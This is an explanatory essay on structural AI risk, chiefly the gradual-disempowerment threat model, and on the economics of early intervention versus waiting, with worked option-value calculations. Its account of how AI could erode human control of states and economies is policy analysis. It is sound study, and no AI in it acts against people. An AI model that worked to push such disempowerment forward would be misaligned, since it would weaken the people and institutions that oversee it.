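# The option value of waiting and of acting early on structural AI risk

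## The choice between early intervention and waiting

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm from the way AI changes institutions, incentives and the balance of power, rather than from a system that fails or a person who misuses one. Such harm can build up while every system works as its makers intended and every user obeys the law. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that researchers often call a risk structural when it arises mainly through feedback loops and cascades, in which minor events interact to produce a disproportionate result.

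Structural harm from AI has no obvious starting point, so it is hard for governments to know when to respond. They can intervene early, which has real downsides and means acting on weak evidence, or they can wait for clearer signs and accept that some of the damage may be permanent by then.

### Gradual disempowerment

The most developed account of a structural risk from AI is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces human participation. It makes six claims. First, large systems such as markets and governments mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees this. Second, people keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without meaning to, because economies and states cannot function without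 human labour and thought. Third, both kinds of influence shrink once AI can do the work. Fourth, where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Fifth, the systems affect one another. A company can use economic power to win favourable regulation, for example, and then use that regulation to gain more economic power. Sixth, if several systems drift away from human interests at the same time, people will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues regard that as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

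The history of rentier states, which live on oil revenue and similar income, offers some support for the middle of this argument. These states depend less on taxing their citizens and can act more independently of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar from a state that lives on taxes from AI profits. But rentier states are only a partial test, because they still need human soldiers and officials. The final claim is an extrapolation, since no society has yet run without human labour.

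In a hypothetical example of this process, caseworkers at a benefits agency start by using an AI system to draft their letters. A year later, the system recommends a decision on each claim and a caseworker approves it. The caseworkers approve nearly everything, so the agency lets the system decide simple claims alone, then most claims, and eventually the first round of appeals. By then, the agency has stopped training new caseworkers because there is little for them to do.

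Each step in automating government decisions has a sound justification. Queues shorten, costs fall, and the decisions may well become more consistent. Kulveit and colleagues list efficiency and lower long-term cost among the incentives that push states toward automation, and they think a heavily automated state might look benevolent, with better services and less petty corruption. The loss of human discretion is harder to see. A caseworker can use judgment when a rule produces an absurd result, or refuse to apply it, which helps keep a state responsive to the people it governs. After the last step, few people remain who could do either. A later government that wanted human decisions back would have to recruit and train a workforce and rebuild the procedures around it.

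Automating one agency might be an improvement on its own, but thousands of such changes, some of which reinforce each other, could disempower a society. If people also lose their wages to AI, more of them will depend on the agency and fewer will pay the taxes that fund it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution would then ease an economic problem while giving the state leverage over people who have lost much of their leverage over it.

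### What a government could do

An early intervention is a costly measure that a government takes before there is clear evidence that the harm is under way. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, which in the benefits agency might mean that an official must personally decide every refusal. They could restrict AI ownership of assets and AI participation in markets. They could also tax AI revenue progressively and use the money to support incomes and subsidise human work in key sectors.

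These measures all give up some of AI's benefits, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more a rule gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it. An official who must sign four hundred refusals a day, for example, will soon comply in name only. The measures also lose much of their effect if only a few countries adopt them. For these reasons, Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, though possibly important ones.

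Reporting duties are a lighter form of intervention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, recommends infrastructure for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to report evidence about shared risks. A similar duty might require public agencies to report how many decisions no official reviewed. Reporting does not stop anything by itself, and its value depends on what a government can still do with the information.

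### Two policies called waiting

People use the word "waiting" for two different policies. A government can delay intervention, leaving the rules as they are while AI deployment continues. Or it can delay deployment, so that the old arrangement stays in place and the caseworkers keep deciding claims. Here, "waiting" without further qualification means delaying intervention.

The distinction explains why opponents and supporters of early rules both appeal to option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, opposes hurried AI bills and borrows from finance the idea of a real option, which gives a firm the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. Rinehart argues that regulators hold this kind of option over new rules and should count the loss of flexibility against using it now. The International Center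 for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* offers a precedent. In 2004 the US Congress restricted new safety regulation of commercial spaceflight for a "learning period", during which companies such as SpaceX kept flying.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) makes the opposite appeal to option value. In its economic model of learning about a dangerous technology, restraint in development or deployment today preserves the option of halting tomorrow if the technology proves too dangerous. The paper judges, in hindsight, however, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and researchers had learned a great deal from building them.

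A recent example of waiting comes from development, before deployment. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by six weeks. Anthropic also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve their successors. Such a delay may give more time to prepare for risks from new capabilities. It would do little to slow the benefits agency, which can keep automating with the models it already has.

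Each side assumes that it could later reverse the change it allows. Rinehart's argument depends on the legislature still being able to regulate effectively after years of deployment. The argument for delaying deployment depends on the government being able to lift restrictions that prove unnecessary, and the case for holding back rules rests partly on doubts that it can. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, defends accepting some loss to freeze the status quo while information comes in, but people in the AI debate disagree about whether to freeze the present law or the present way of running institutions.

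*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms should time their adoption of AI, cites a warning from management research that a real option requires a credible right to act later and a meaningful decision to make then. A government that could not realistically act in five years' time has no option to preserve. This is one reason *Radical Optionality* pairs restraint in regulation with an early effort to build up the government's capacity to regulate.

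### The dilemma of control and the evidence dilemma

The tension between acting early and waiting predates modern AI. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology*. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the problems were plain, but change had become difficult because so much else depended on the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the effects are hard to foresee early on because young technologies are still changing, and their effects become evident only as people deploy them, scale them up and build them into social and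 economic life.

In the benefits agency, the same process produces both the knowledge and the loss of control. The public would learn what automated decisions do by watching the system decide claims for several years, and the caseworkers leave during those years.

Collingridge thought that people make decisions about new technologies under ignorance, without knowing enough about the possible outcomes to calculate probabilities, so he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He advised preferring decisions that are "corrigible", meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that the mistake does only small damage that they can undo at little expense. Genus and Stirling stress in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he also wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to manage entrenchment, the process by which other things come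 to depend on a technology. The agency could follow this advice by automating one region first and keeping a trained staff in the others.

That staff costs money, and Collingridge accepted that corrigibility is expensive. Croy objects that a decision-maker cannot judge how much to spend on it without some idea of how likely and how severe the mistakes will be, and Collingridge had ruled out that kind of prediction. Croy replies that prediction comes in degrees, and that developers should keep at least some corrigible options among those they pursue. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because an agency that pays for spare caseworkers is relying on a rough probability whether or not anyone writes it down. Structural risk also makes it harder to discover mistakes quickly, which is the first half of Collingridge's definition. Kulveit and colleagues fear that gradual disempowerment would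 undermine the mechanisms by which societies normally correct their course, and that people might not recognise some of the harms in advance.

The modern counterpart of Collingridge's problem is what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. An earlier edition, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), warned more strongly that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible", and gave a sudden leap in capabilities as its example. Structural risk doesn't require such a leap, since ordinary staff turnover can take an institution past the point where it can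 easily reverse course.

Collingridge was concerned that technologies become hard to change. Bengio and colleagues add that rules can become hard to change too, so a mistake made by acting early may also last.

In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that governments get more than one chance to regulate. Legislators can revise a rule when they know more, and inaction is also a decision that shapes society. Early rules may well address the wrong risk. In the first years of steam trains, the authorities worried about passengers suffocating at 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding boilers. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser see this as a reason to build learning into regulation, but they admit that consensus is hard to reach and that rules tend to persist even when new evidence suggests a change. The ability to revise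 rules therefore only partly resolves the dilemma between acting early and waiting.

### Probabilities and costs

A numerical example helps to compare early intervention with waiting, though its numbers do not estimate any real risk. Suppose that a structural harm has a probability of 0.2 and would cause society a loss of 100 units, and that an intervention today costs 15 units and prevents the harm entirely.

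Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so acting now at a cost of 15 has an expected net benefit of 5 compared with never acting. There is still an 80% chance that the government will have spent 15 to prevent a harm that would not have occurred.

The figure of 0.2 is a prior probability, meaning the probability before a new piece of evidence arrives. The revised figure afterwards is the posterior probability. Bayes's rule connects the two:

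P(harm | sign) = P(sign | harm) × P(harm) ÷ P(sign)

Suppose a warning sign appears 80% of the time when the harm is real (its sensitivity) and 20% of the time when it is not (its false alarm rate). Among 100 such cases, 20 involve real harm, and the sign appears in 16 of them. It also appears in 16 of the 80 cases without harm. Half of the 32 warnings are therefore genuine, so the posterior probability of harm is 0.5. If the sign does not appear, the probability drops to 4 in 68, or about 0.06.

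Discounting gives less weight to costs and benefits that arrive later. At a rate of 5% a year, a harm of 100 that arrives in ten years counts as 100 ÷ 1.05¹⁰, or about 61, today. This reduces the expected harm from 20 to about 12, which is less than the 15 that the intervention costs, so the discount rate alone can change whether intervening is worthwhile.

A sunk cost is one that cannot be recovered once paid. If the government spends 15 and the harm proves unreal, the 15 is gone. Deploying AI also involves sunk costs, and *Pilot Early, Commit Late* treats a firm's immediate deployment as irreversible because the firm cannot recover what it spent on implementation. The study draws on the standard result that, when the future is uncertain, a firm should generally require more than a positive expected return before making an irreversible investment. The expected benefit of 5 therefore shows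 that acting now is better than never acting, but it doesn't show that the government should act today, because the government could also wait to see whether the warning sign appears and decide then.

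## How the value of waiting is calculated

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how the option to decide later can reverse the result of an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

### A second date for the decision

Suppose the government can intervene either today or in five years, when it will know for certain whether the harm is real. Certainty is the most favourable assumption for waiting, because in practice warning signs would sometimes be wrong. The other figures stay the same, and the example ignores discounting.

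Never acting costs 20 on average and acting today costs 15, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends acting.

If society loses nothing while the government waits, waiting is far cheaper than either alternative. The government pays 15 only if the harm proves real, so the average cost is 0.2 × 15 = 3. In the other four cases out of five, it avoids spending money on a harm that would never have occurred.

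Waiting usually causes losses, however. In the benefits agency, some people would lose benefits that no later reform could restore, and returning decisions to humans would cost more once the caseworkers had left. Two numbers can represent these losses. The locked-in share, *s*, is the fraction of the harm that the government can no longer prevent after waiting. The cost multiplier, *g*, is the cost of the same intervention after waiting divided by its cost now.

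Let *s* be 0.3 and *g* be 2. If the harm proves real, society suffers 30 units of it regardless, and the government pays 30 instead of 15 to prevent the other 70. The average cost of waiting is then:

0.2 × (30 + 30) = 12

This is four times the cost of waiting when nothing is lost, but still 3 less than the cost of acting today. The government should therefore wait, even though acting today is better than never acting.

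The same calculation works for other numbers. Write *p* for the probability of harm, *H* for its size and *C* for the cost of acting today:

- Never acting costs *pH*.
- Acting today costs *C*.
- Waiting costs *p*(*sH* + *gC*), provided that the late intervention is still worth its price. Here it is, because the government would pay 30 to prevent 70.

Under the ordinary rule, the government acts when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *H*, which is 15 ÷ 100 = 0.15. If it can also wait, it should act today only when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*sH* + *gC*), which is 15 ÷ 60 = 0.25. So when *p* is between 0.15 and 0.25, the government should act under the ordinary rule but wait under the option analysis. Below 0.15, it should not act today under either method, but it still does better to keep watching than to dismiss the matter, because it can then intervene late if it has to.

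That range is narrow compared with the spread in estimates of AI risk. A government should wait if it puts the probability at 0.2 and act if it puts it at 0.3, but few people could justify choosing one figure over the other.

The two options also differ in risk, which the averages don't show. Acting today costs 15 for certain, while waiting has a four-in-five chance of costing nothing and a one-in-five chance of costing 60. A risk-neutral government considers only the average cost and prefers to wait, but one that particularly wants to avoid large losses could reasonably accept an average cost 3 higher in exchange for certainty.

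### From forests to factories

Economists first worked out this reasoning for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can reduce its net benefits, so an efficient policy will generally restrict it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, analysed a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

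The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a government that can clear a forest for farming now or leave the choice until later. If the government waits and the forest turns out to contain very valuable genetic information, keeping it is worth 320 and clearing it is worth 140. If the information turns out to be worth little, keeping the forest is worth 60 and clearing it is still worth 140. A government that waits can therefore keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, whereas one that must decide today has to choose the same course for both. Averaging the forest's two values does not remove this disadvantage.

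Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, interpreted this advantage, which economists call the quasi-option value, as the value of information about future returns on the condition that nobody has developed the land yet. Hanemann also found that some of the conclusions change when a developer can choose any level of development instead of all or nothing. That qualification applies to AI policy too, since a government could require human decisions in only one region or for only one kind of claim.

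A separate literature applied similar reasoning to business investment, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) brought it to a wide audience. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives a simple case. A factory costs $800 to build and will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected revenue from a factory built today is worth $1,100, so building it yields an expected profit of $300.

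The firm does better by waiting a year and building only if the price rises. The factory would then be worth $1,650 and yield a profit of $850. Since the price has a 50% chance of rising and the profit would come a year later, the plan is worth 0.5 × $850 ÷ 1.1, or about $386 today. Pindyck treats this $386 as part of the cost of building now, because a firm that builds gives up the chance to wait. This brings the full cost to $1,186, more than the $1,100 the factory is worth. If the factory cost less than $642, however, the firm should build at once, because the revenue lost during the year would outweigh the benefit of seeing the new price.

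In structural risk, the intervention corresponds to the factory. It has a cost that the government cannot recover, and its return is the harm it prevents. The comparison is weakest for delay. McDonald and Siegel (1982) begin *The Value of Waiting to Invest* with a proposed canal through the Everglades, the Florida wetlands, and point out that building the canal is essentially irreversible, while putting it off is reversible. But a government that puts off intervening in the automation of its own agencies cannot reverse all the effects of the delay, so the example needs to include a locked-in share.

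### Traeger's option values

Environmental economists and investment theorists developed different measures of the value of waiting. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines both in a single two-period model, so one can calculate both for the same decision.

Acting today has a value of −15 in the example. Not acting today has a value that depends on what the government can do afterwards, and Traeger distinguishes three situations:

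- *Now or never.* The government has no later opportunity. Not acting today means never acting, which has a value of −20.
- *Postponement without learning.* The government can intervene in five years but will know no more than it does today. Intervening then without better information would cost 30 and leave an average of 0.2 × 30 = 6 in locked-in harm, for a total of 36. Never acting is cheaper, so the value is again −20.
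- *Postponement with learning.* The government can intervene in five years and will know whether the harm is real. This is the policy of waiting calculated above, with a value of −12.

Four quantities follow from these values.

| Quantity | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net present value (NPV) | Gain from acting today compared with never acting | −15 − (−20) | 5 |
| Quasi-option value | Gain from expected learning, given that the government postpones | −12 − (−20) | 8 |
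| Simple option value | Gain from being able to act later without learning anything | −20 − (−20) | 0 |
| Dixit-Pindyck value | Gain from being able to wait and learn, compared with the best choice if the decision were now or never | −12 − (−15) | 3 |

Each measure of option value has its own decision rule. Traeger shows that acting today is best only if the two option values, quasi and simple, add up to less than the net present value. In the example, the net present value is 5 and the sum is 8 + 0, so the government should wait. The decision-maker should also postpone if the Dixit-Pindyck value is positive. If it is zero, the ordinary rule applies, which is to act if the net present value is positive. In the example, the Dixit-Pindyck value is 3, so the government should again wait.

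The simple option value is zero because a late intervention isn't worth buying without new information. If waiting caused no lasting harm and didn't raise the price, the government could buy the same protection in five years for 15. The simple option value would then be 5, and the quasi-option value would rise to 12.

All 8 units on the side of waiting come from learning. If the government reached the second date knowing no more than it does today, the quasi-option value would be zero, and the net present value of 5 would be enough to justify acting now. Someone who recommends waiting in this example therefore has to explain where the information will come from, because uncertainty and an irreversible cost are not enough to justify waiting. The OECD likewise says that delaying an environmental decision gains nothing if the delay cannot reduce ignorance.

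### Why the two measures differ

The quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck option value each measure an aspect of waiting and are sometimes equal. The table below shows how they change with the probability of harm. The simple option value is zero in every row.

| Probability of harm | Cost of never acting | Cost of acting today | Cost of waiting | NPV | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck value | Best policy |
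|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 15 | 6 | −5 | 4 | 4 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 5 | 8 | 3 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 30 | 15 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 0 | Act today |

At a probability of 0.1, acting today is worse than never acting, so both measures compare waiting with never acting, and both equal 4. At 0.2, acting today is better than never acting, so the Dixit-Pindyck value compares waiting with acting today and equals 3. The quasi-option value still uses never acting as its baseline.

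In the row for 0.3, the quasi-option value rises to 12, yet the government should act today. Information would be worth a lot only if the government had postponed, because a government that acts today doesn't need it. A large quasi-option value is therefore a reason to wait only if it exceeds the net present value of acting.

The opposite mistake is to leave out the simple option value. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) calculates both measures for a version of the widget factory in which every price and cost is twice as high. At Pindyck's scale, the quasi-option value is about $114. A firm that compared only this with the $300 profit from building now would build. But the firm could also build next year without having learned anything, and the simple option value of doing so is about $273. The two values add up to about $386, the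 figure Pindyck found, so waiting is the better choice.

The two measures also peak at different probabilities of harm. In the structural risk example, the quasi-option value is highest, at about 17, when the probability is about 0.43. At that point, a government that had postponed and learned nothing would be indifferent between intervening late and never intervening, so information would help it most. The Dixit-Pindyck value is highest, at 6, when the probability is 0.15. At that point, the government is indifferent between acting today and never acting, and being able to wait improves on both options by the largest amount.

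Some of the confusion comes from the economics literature. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) argued that the two measures were equivalent, which would have allowed environmental economists to use the much larger body of results on investment. Fisher takes the difference between the decision-maker's best outcome with learning and the best outcome without it, then cancels the terms for investing now because they appear in both. This cancellation is invalid because each best outcome is the larger of two values, and subtracting one maximum from another does not remove a value that appears in both.

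In the structural risk example, the best outcome is −12 with learning (the better of −15 and −12) and −15 without it (the better of −15 and −20), so the difference is 3. The mistake is to cancel the −15 from both comparisons, which leaves −12 and −20. The difference then becomes 8, which is the quasi-option value. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the two measures are equal only in special cases, and Fisher conceded the point in a reply.

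In 1985, Fisher and Hanemann were already trying to dispel misconceptions about the term "quasi-option value" in *Quasi-Option Value*. Environmental economists also use "option value" on its own to mean the difference between the most that people would pay in advance to keep something available and the benefit they can expect from it. That difference depends on people's attitudes to risk and can be negative, whereas the quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value can never be negative and don't depend on risk aversion.

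Economists still disagree about which measure to use. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* concludes that the quasi-option value has little practical use, because it leads to bad decisions when used alone and gives the same answer as the Dixit-Pindyck value once corrected. Traeger agrees that the Dixit-Pindyck value is probably the simplest decision rule, but thinks that the quasi-option and simple option values explain the trade-off better. For structural risk, Traeger's view seems more persuasive. A Dixit-Pindyck value of 3 favours waiting, but it doesn't show that the recommendation depends entirely on learning, the assumption that critics of waiting are most likely to dispute.

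### The investment threshold in continuous time

Real decision-makers have more than two dates to choose from. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (the published version of their 1982 paper), McDonald and Siegel (1986) solved the problem for an investor who can act at any moment. The investor can pay a fixed, unrecoverable cost *I* to receive a project worth *V*. *V* is known today but changes unpredictably over time, in percentage steps whose typical size is the volatility, σ. The investor must decide how high *V* has to rise before paying *I* is worthwhile.

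The solution also depends on the discount rate, *r*, and the payout rate, δ, which is the income the finished project would yield each year as a share of its value. An investor who waits gives up that income, so δ measures the cost of delay. Pindyck compares it to the dividend that a shareholder receives but the holder of an option on the share does not. If δ were zero, delay would cost nothing and the investor would never invest, however valuable the project became.

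Pindyck derives the threshold in three steps. First, the option to invest must earn the same return as any other asset of equal risk, which gives an equation for its value at each level of *V*. The solution has the form *aV*^β, where *a* is a constant and β is the positive root of:

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

Second, at the threshold, the option must be worth exactly what the investor would gain by using it, *V* − *I*. Third, the value of the option and the gain from investing must also rise at the same rate there, or the investor could do better with a slightly different threshold. Together these conditions give the value at which to invest:

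V* = β ÷ (β − 1) × I

In the textbook case, the discount rate and the payout rate are both 4% and the volatility is 20%. Because *r* and δ are equal, the middle term disappears and the equation becomes 0.02β(β − 1) = 0.04, so β is 2 and V* is 2*I*. The investor should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. Under the ordinary rule, the investor would go ahead as soon as the project was worth what it cost. Investing at that point would earn no profit and give up the right to invest later, which is worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost.

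The threshold is sensitive to volatility and the payout rate. If volatility rises to 30%, the project must be worth about 2.8 times its cost. Higher volatility makes waiting more valuable because very good outcomes become more likely, and the investor can avoid the very bad ones by not investing. If volatility stays at 20% but the payout rate doubles to 8%, the required ratio falls to about 1.4, because the investor gives up more in payouts by waiting.

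The two-date example has the same kind of threshold. The government should act today only if the probability of harm is at least 0.25. At that probability, the intervention costs 15 units and prevents an expected 25 units of harm, so the benefit must be at least about 1.67 times the cost. This ratio is close to the textbook figure only because of the numbers chosen for *s* and *g*.

Few estimates exist of how much waiting is worth in practice, and they vary widely. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but the quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about improving water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation people wanted for giving up a year of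 learning was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither result transfers directly to AI, but the Costa Rican study suggests that calculating option value may matter less than the estimates of harm used in the calculation.

### What has no counterpart in structural risk

Several of the assumptions behind the factor of two fail for structural risk from AI. In the model, an investor can observe *V* at every moment, which an oil company can nearly do by looking at oil prices. McDonald and Siegel recognise that a government could not sell the future benefits of the Everglades canal on a market, and they use the analysts' best estimate of those benefits as *V*. For gradual disempowerment, *V* would be the expected harm that an intervention prevents, which is the product of a probability and a loss that are both disputed.

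There is also no record from which to estimate the volatility. The textbook figure of 20% is close to the volatility McDonald and Siegel give for the stock market, which investors can measure from past prices. Expert opinion about AI risk changes from year to year, but those changes may reflect fashion or a different choice of experts as well as new evidence.

The model also assumes that *V* follows a random walk that never settles and can grow without limit. A probability of harm cannot rise above one, and evidence may leave it unchanged for years before one discovery moves it a long way. The model further assumes that information arrives simply because time passes. Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, calls this the usual assumption and illustrates it with someone who learns next year's oil price by waiting a year and opening a newspaper. No comparable source reports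 the degree to which a society has lost control of its institutions.

Option pricing also requires an asset, or a combination of assets, whose price moves exactly with *V*. Investors can then value the option without knowing anyone's attitude to risk. Pindyck explains in the 1990 paper that the mathematics still works without such an asset, but generally no theory determines the correct discount rate. No traded asset tracks the loss of human influence over the state, so a government would have to choose the rate itself.

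A rise in *V* is good news for an investor, because the opportunity has become more valuable, but bad news for a government considering an intervention, because it means the expected harm has risen. The option to intervene reduces that loss but doesn't turn it into a gain. This doesn't affect when a risk-neutral government should act, since only the comparison between policies matters. But if a government wants to avoid the worst outcomes, a threshold that rises with volatility could lead it to wait longest when the possible losses are most extreme.

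Delay also has different consequences. An investor who waits misses income, which the payout rate represents, but the project remains available. With structural risk, part of the harm becomes permanent during the delay and intervention becomes more expensive. McDonald and Siegel allow the cost of investing to change at random, whereas the cost of intervening rises because people reorganise their institutions around the technology in the meantime.

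Finally, the basic model assumes that the option never expires. A government may lose its ability to intervene, for example because the companies it would regulate have become too powerful. McDonald and Siegel come closer to this case in an extension that adds a constant chance that the project's value will suddenly fall to zero, making the option worthless. They show that this has the same effect as a higher discount rate. With a 4% chance each year, the textbook threshold falls from 2 to about 1.64 times the cost. The risk of losing the opportunity is thus a reason to act on a smaller expected benefit. If each year of AI deployment makes intervention harder, that risk would grow as the government waits, and the model's constant rate would understate it.

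## Irreversible harm against irreversible policy costs

Irreversibility can justify either acting early or waiting, because a government cannot undo the harm if it acts too late or recover what it has spent if it acts too soon.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes both irreversible harm and irreversible policy costs for pollution. A government might force coal-burning power stations to install scrubbers, which clean their exhaust gases, and then learn that the pollution did little damage. The stations could not recover the money. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out the value of waiting for better evidence before spending it, which biases the analysis towards such policies. But acid rain can damage a lake permanently. A policy that prevents permanent damage has what Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit", and ordinary analysis leaves that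 out too, which biases it against the policy. Whether a government should wait depends on which bias is larger.

### Pindyck's two-period model

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, compares the two effects in a model of a government that can end emissions of a pollutant today or wait ten years to decide. The policy costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable. Without the policy, emitters release 300,000 tons a year, and 2% of the accumulated stock disappears naturally each year. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year. In ten years that figure will change to $10 or $30, with equal probability, and stay there. The discount rate is 4%.

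In the ordinary calculation, a single ton does $20 of damage a year, which shrinks by 2% a year through decay and by 4% through discounting, so the total is $20 ÷ 0.06, or about $333. A year's emissions therefore do about $100 million of damage, and preventing them forever is worth $100 million ÷ 0.04 = $2.5 billion. The policy costs $2 billion, so its net present value is $0.5 billion. Under this analysis, the policy should be adopted today.

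A government that waits will adopt the policy only if the damage rises to $30 a ton. Waiting has two effects:

- *It saves money.* The government keeps $2 billion today and has a 50% chance of spending it in ten years, which costs about $0.670 billion in today's money. The saving is $1.330 billion.
- *It allows more pollution.* Ten more years of emissions do $0.824 billion of damage. If the damage per ton then falls to $10, the government never adopts the policy, and the continuing emissions add an expected $0.419 billion. The loss is $1.243 billion.

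Waiting therefore wins by $0.087 billion, although adopting the policy today is better than never adopting it.

Pindyck then halves the decay rate to 1%, so half of any ton remains after about 69 years instead of 35. Waiting saves the same amount, but the loss from waiting rises to $1.492 billion, so acting today is better by $0.162 billion.

Slower decay also increases the total damage, so greater irreversibility explains only part of this change. The structural risk example, whose numbers are illustrative, separates these effects because the locked-in share *s* can rise while the harm stays at 100. Acting today costs 15, and waiting costs 0.2 × (100*s* + 30), so the costs are equal when *s* is 0.45. A government that expects waiting to lock in more than 45% of the harm should act today, even if waiting would show for certain whether the harm was real.

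Permanent harm alone doesn't justify acting early. In another version of Pindyck's model, the pollutant never decays and the government can adopt the policy at any time. Under Pindyck's main assumptions about uncertainty, the government should still wait until the expected benefits are more than twice the cost, because each year of delay adds only a little to a large existing stock of pollutant and the policy remains available at the same cost. Neither condition is safe to assume for structural risk, as the loss of the benefits agency's caseworkers illustrates.

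The cost of the first emissions cuts also matters. Pindyck considers a government that chooses how far to cut emissions, when each further ton costs more to cut than the last. If the first ton costs $4,000, waiting is worth $0.068 billion more than acting today, because the government can later choose between a large cut and a very small one. If the first ton costs $1,000, larger cuts are worthwhile whatever the government learns, and acting today is worth $0.076 billion more than waiting. Information is worth less when it is less likely to show that the early spending was a mistake.

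### The good news principle

Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive in Pindyck's model, even though pollution is long-lasting. Suppose the damage per ton will change to $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30. The average is still $20, but the advantage of waiting rises from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion. With the slower decay rate, acting today was better under the narrower range of damages, but waiting is now better by $0.341 billion.

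A worse worst case favours delay even though waiting allows more pollution. If the damage proves high, a government that waited will adopt the policy in year ten, and emissions will be zero from then on under either plan. Waiting therefore adds only ten years of pollution. That pollution does more damage than before in the bad case and less in the good case, so the average damage is unchanged.

In the good case, a government that waited never adopts the policy. It saves $2 billion and accepts the continuing emissions. Those emissions do some damage at $10 a ton but none at $0, so the government would regret an early policy more at $0. Only the low figure affects the comparison. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", after the "bad news principle" that the economist Ben Bernanke described for business investment in 1983.

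The structural risk example behaves the same way. Suppose the harm is 200 with probability 0.1, instead of 100 with probability 0.2. The expected harm is still 20, and acting today still costs 15. But the cost of waiting falls from 12 to 0.1 × (60 + 30) = 9, because the government is only half as likely to need the late intervention.

This result assumes that a larger harm is no harder to undo. If the locked-in share were 0.6 for the larger harm, waiting would cost 0.1 × (120 + 30) = 15, as much as acting today. Gradual disempowerment could well violate this assumption, because people who lose more influence are less able to recover it, so the worst outcomes are probably also the most permanent. A government that dislikes large losses has another reason to be cautious about the principle, because the worst result of waiting rises from 60 to 90 even when the locked-in share stays at 0.3.

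### The dispute over climate policy

Climate economists have argued for decades about whether irreversible harm or irreversible policy costs matter more. In the 1970s, Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step, which is called the irreversibility effect. Many economists concluded that governments should cut greenhouse gas emissions further if they expect better information about the damage.

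Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that this conclusion does not follow. They relied on a 1980 paper by the economist Larry Epstein, who had found that the earlier proofs covered only special cases. Epstein derived one condition that guarantees the irreversibility effect and another that guarantees its opposite. Even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither, so the theory doesn't predict whether expected learning should lead to larger or smaller emissions cuts today. Ulph and Ulph derived their own condition under which the effect holds. In the working-paper version, they also added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model. For most of the values they tried, a government that expected to learn should cut emissions less today than one that did not.

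Learning can have this effect because it improves later decisions. A government that will know more in twenty years can plan to cut emissions sharply if the news is bad, so it has less need to insure against bad news now. If the news is good, it will have avoided paying for large cuts it didn't need. The permanence of the gas changes this reasoning only if the government might later want to remove gas already in the air and be unable to.

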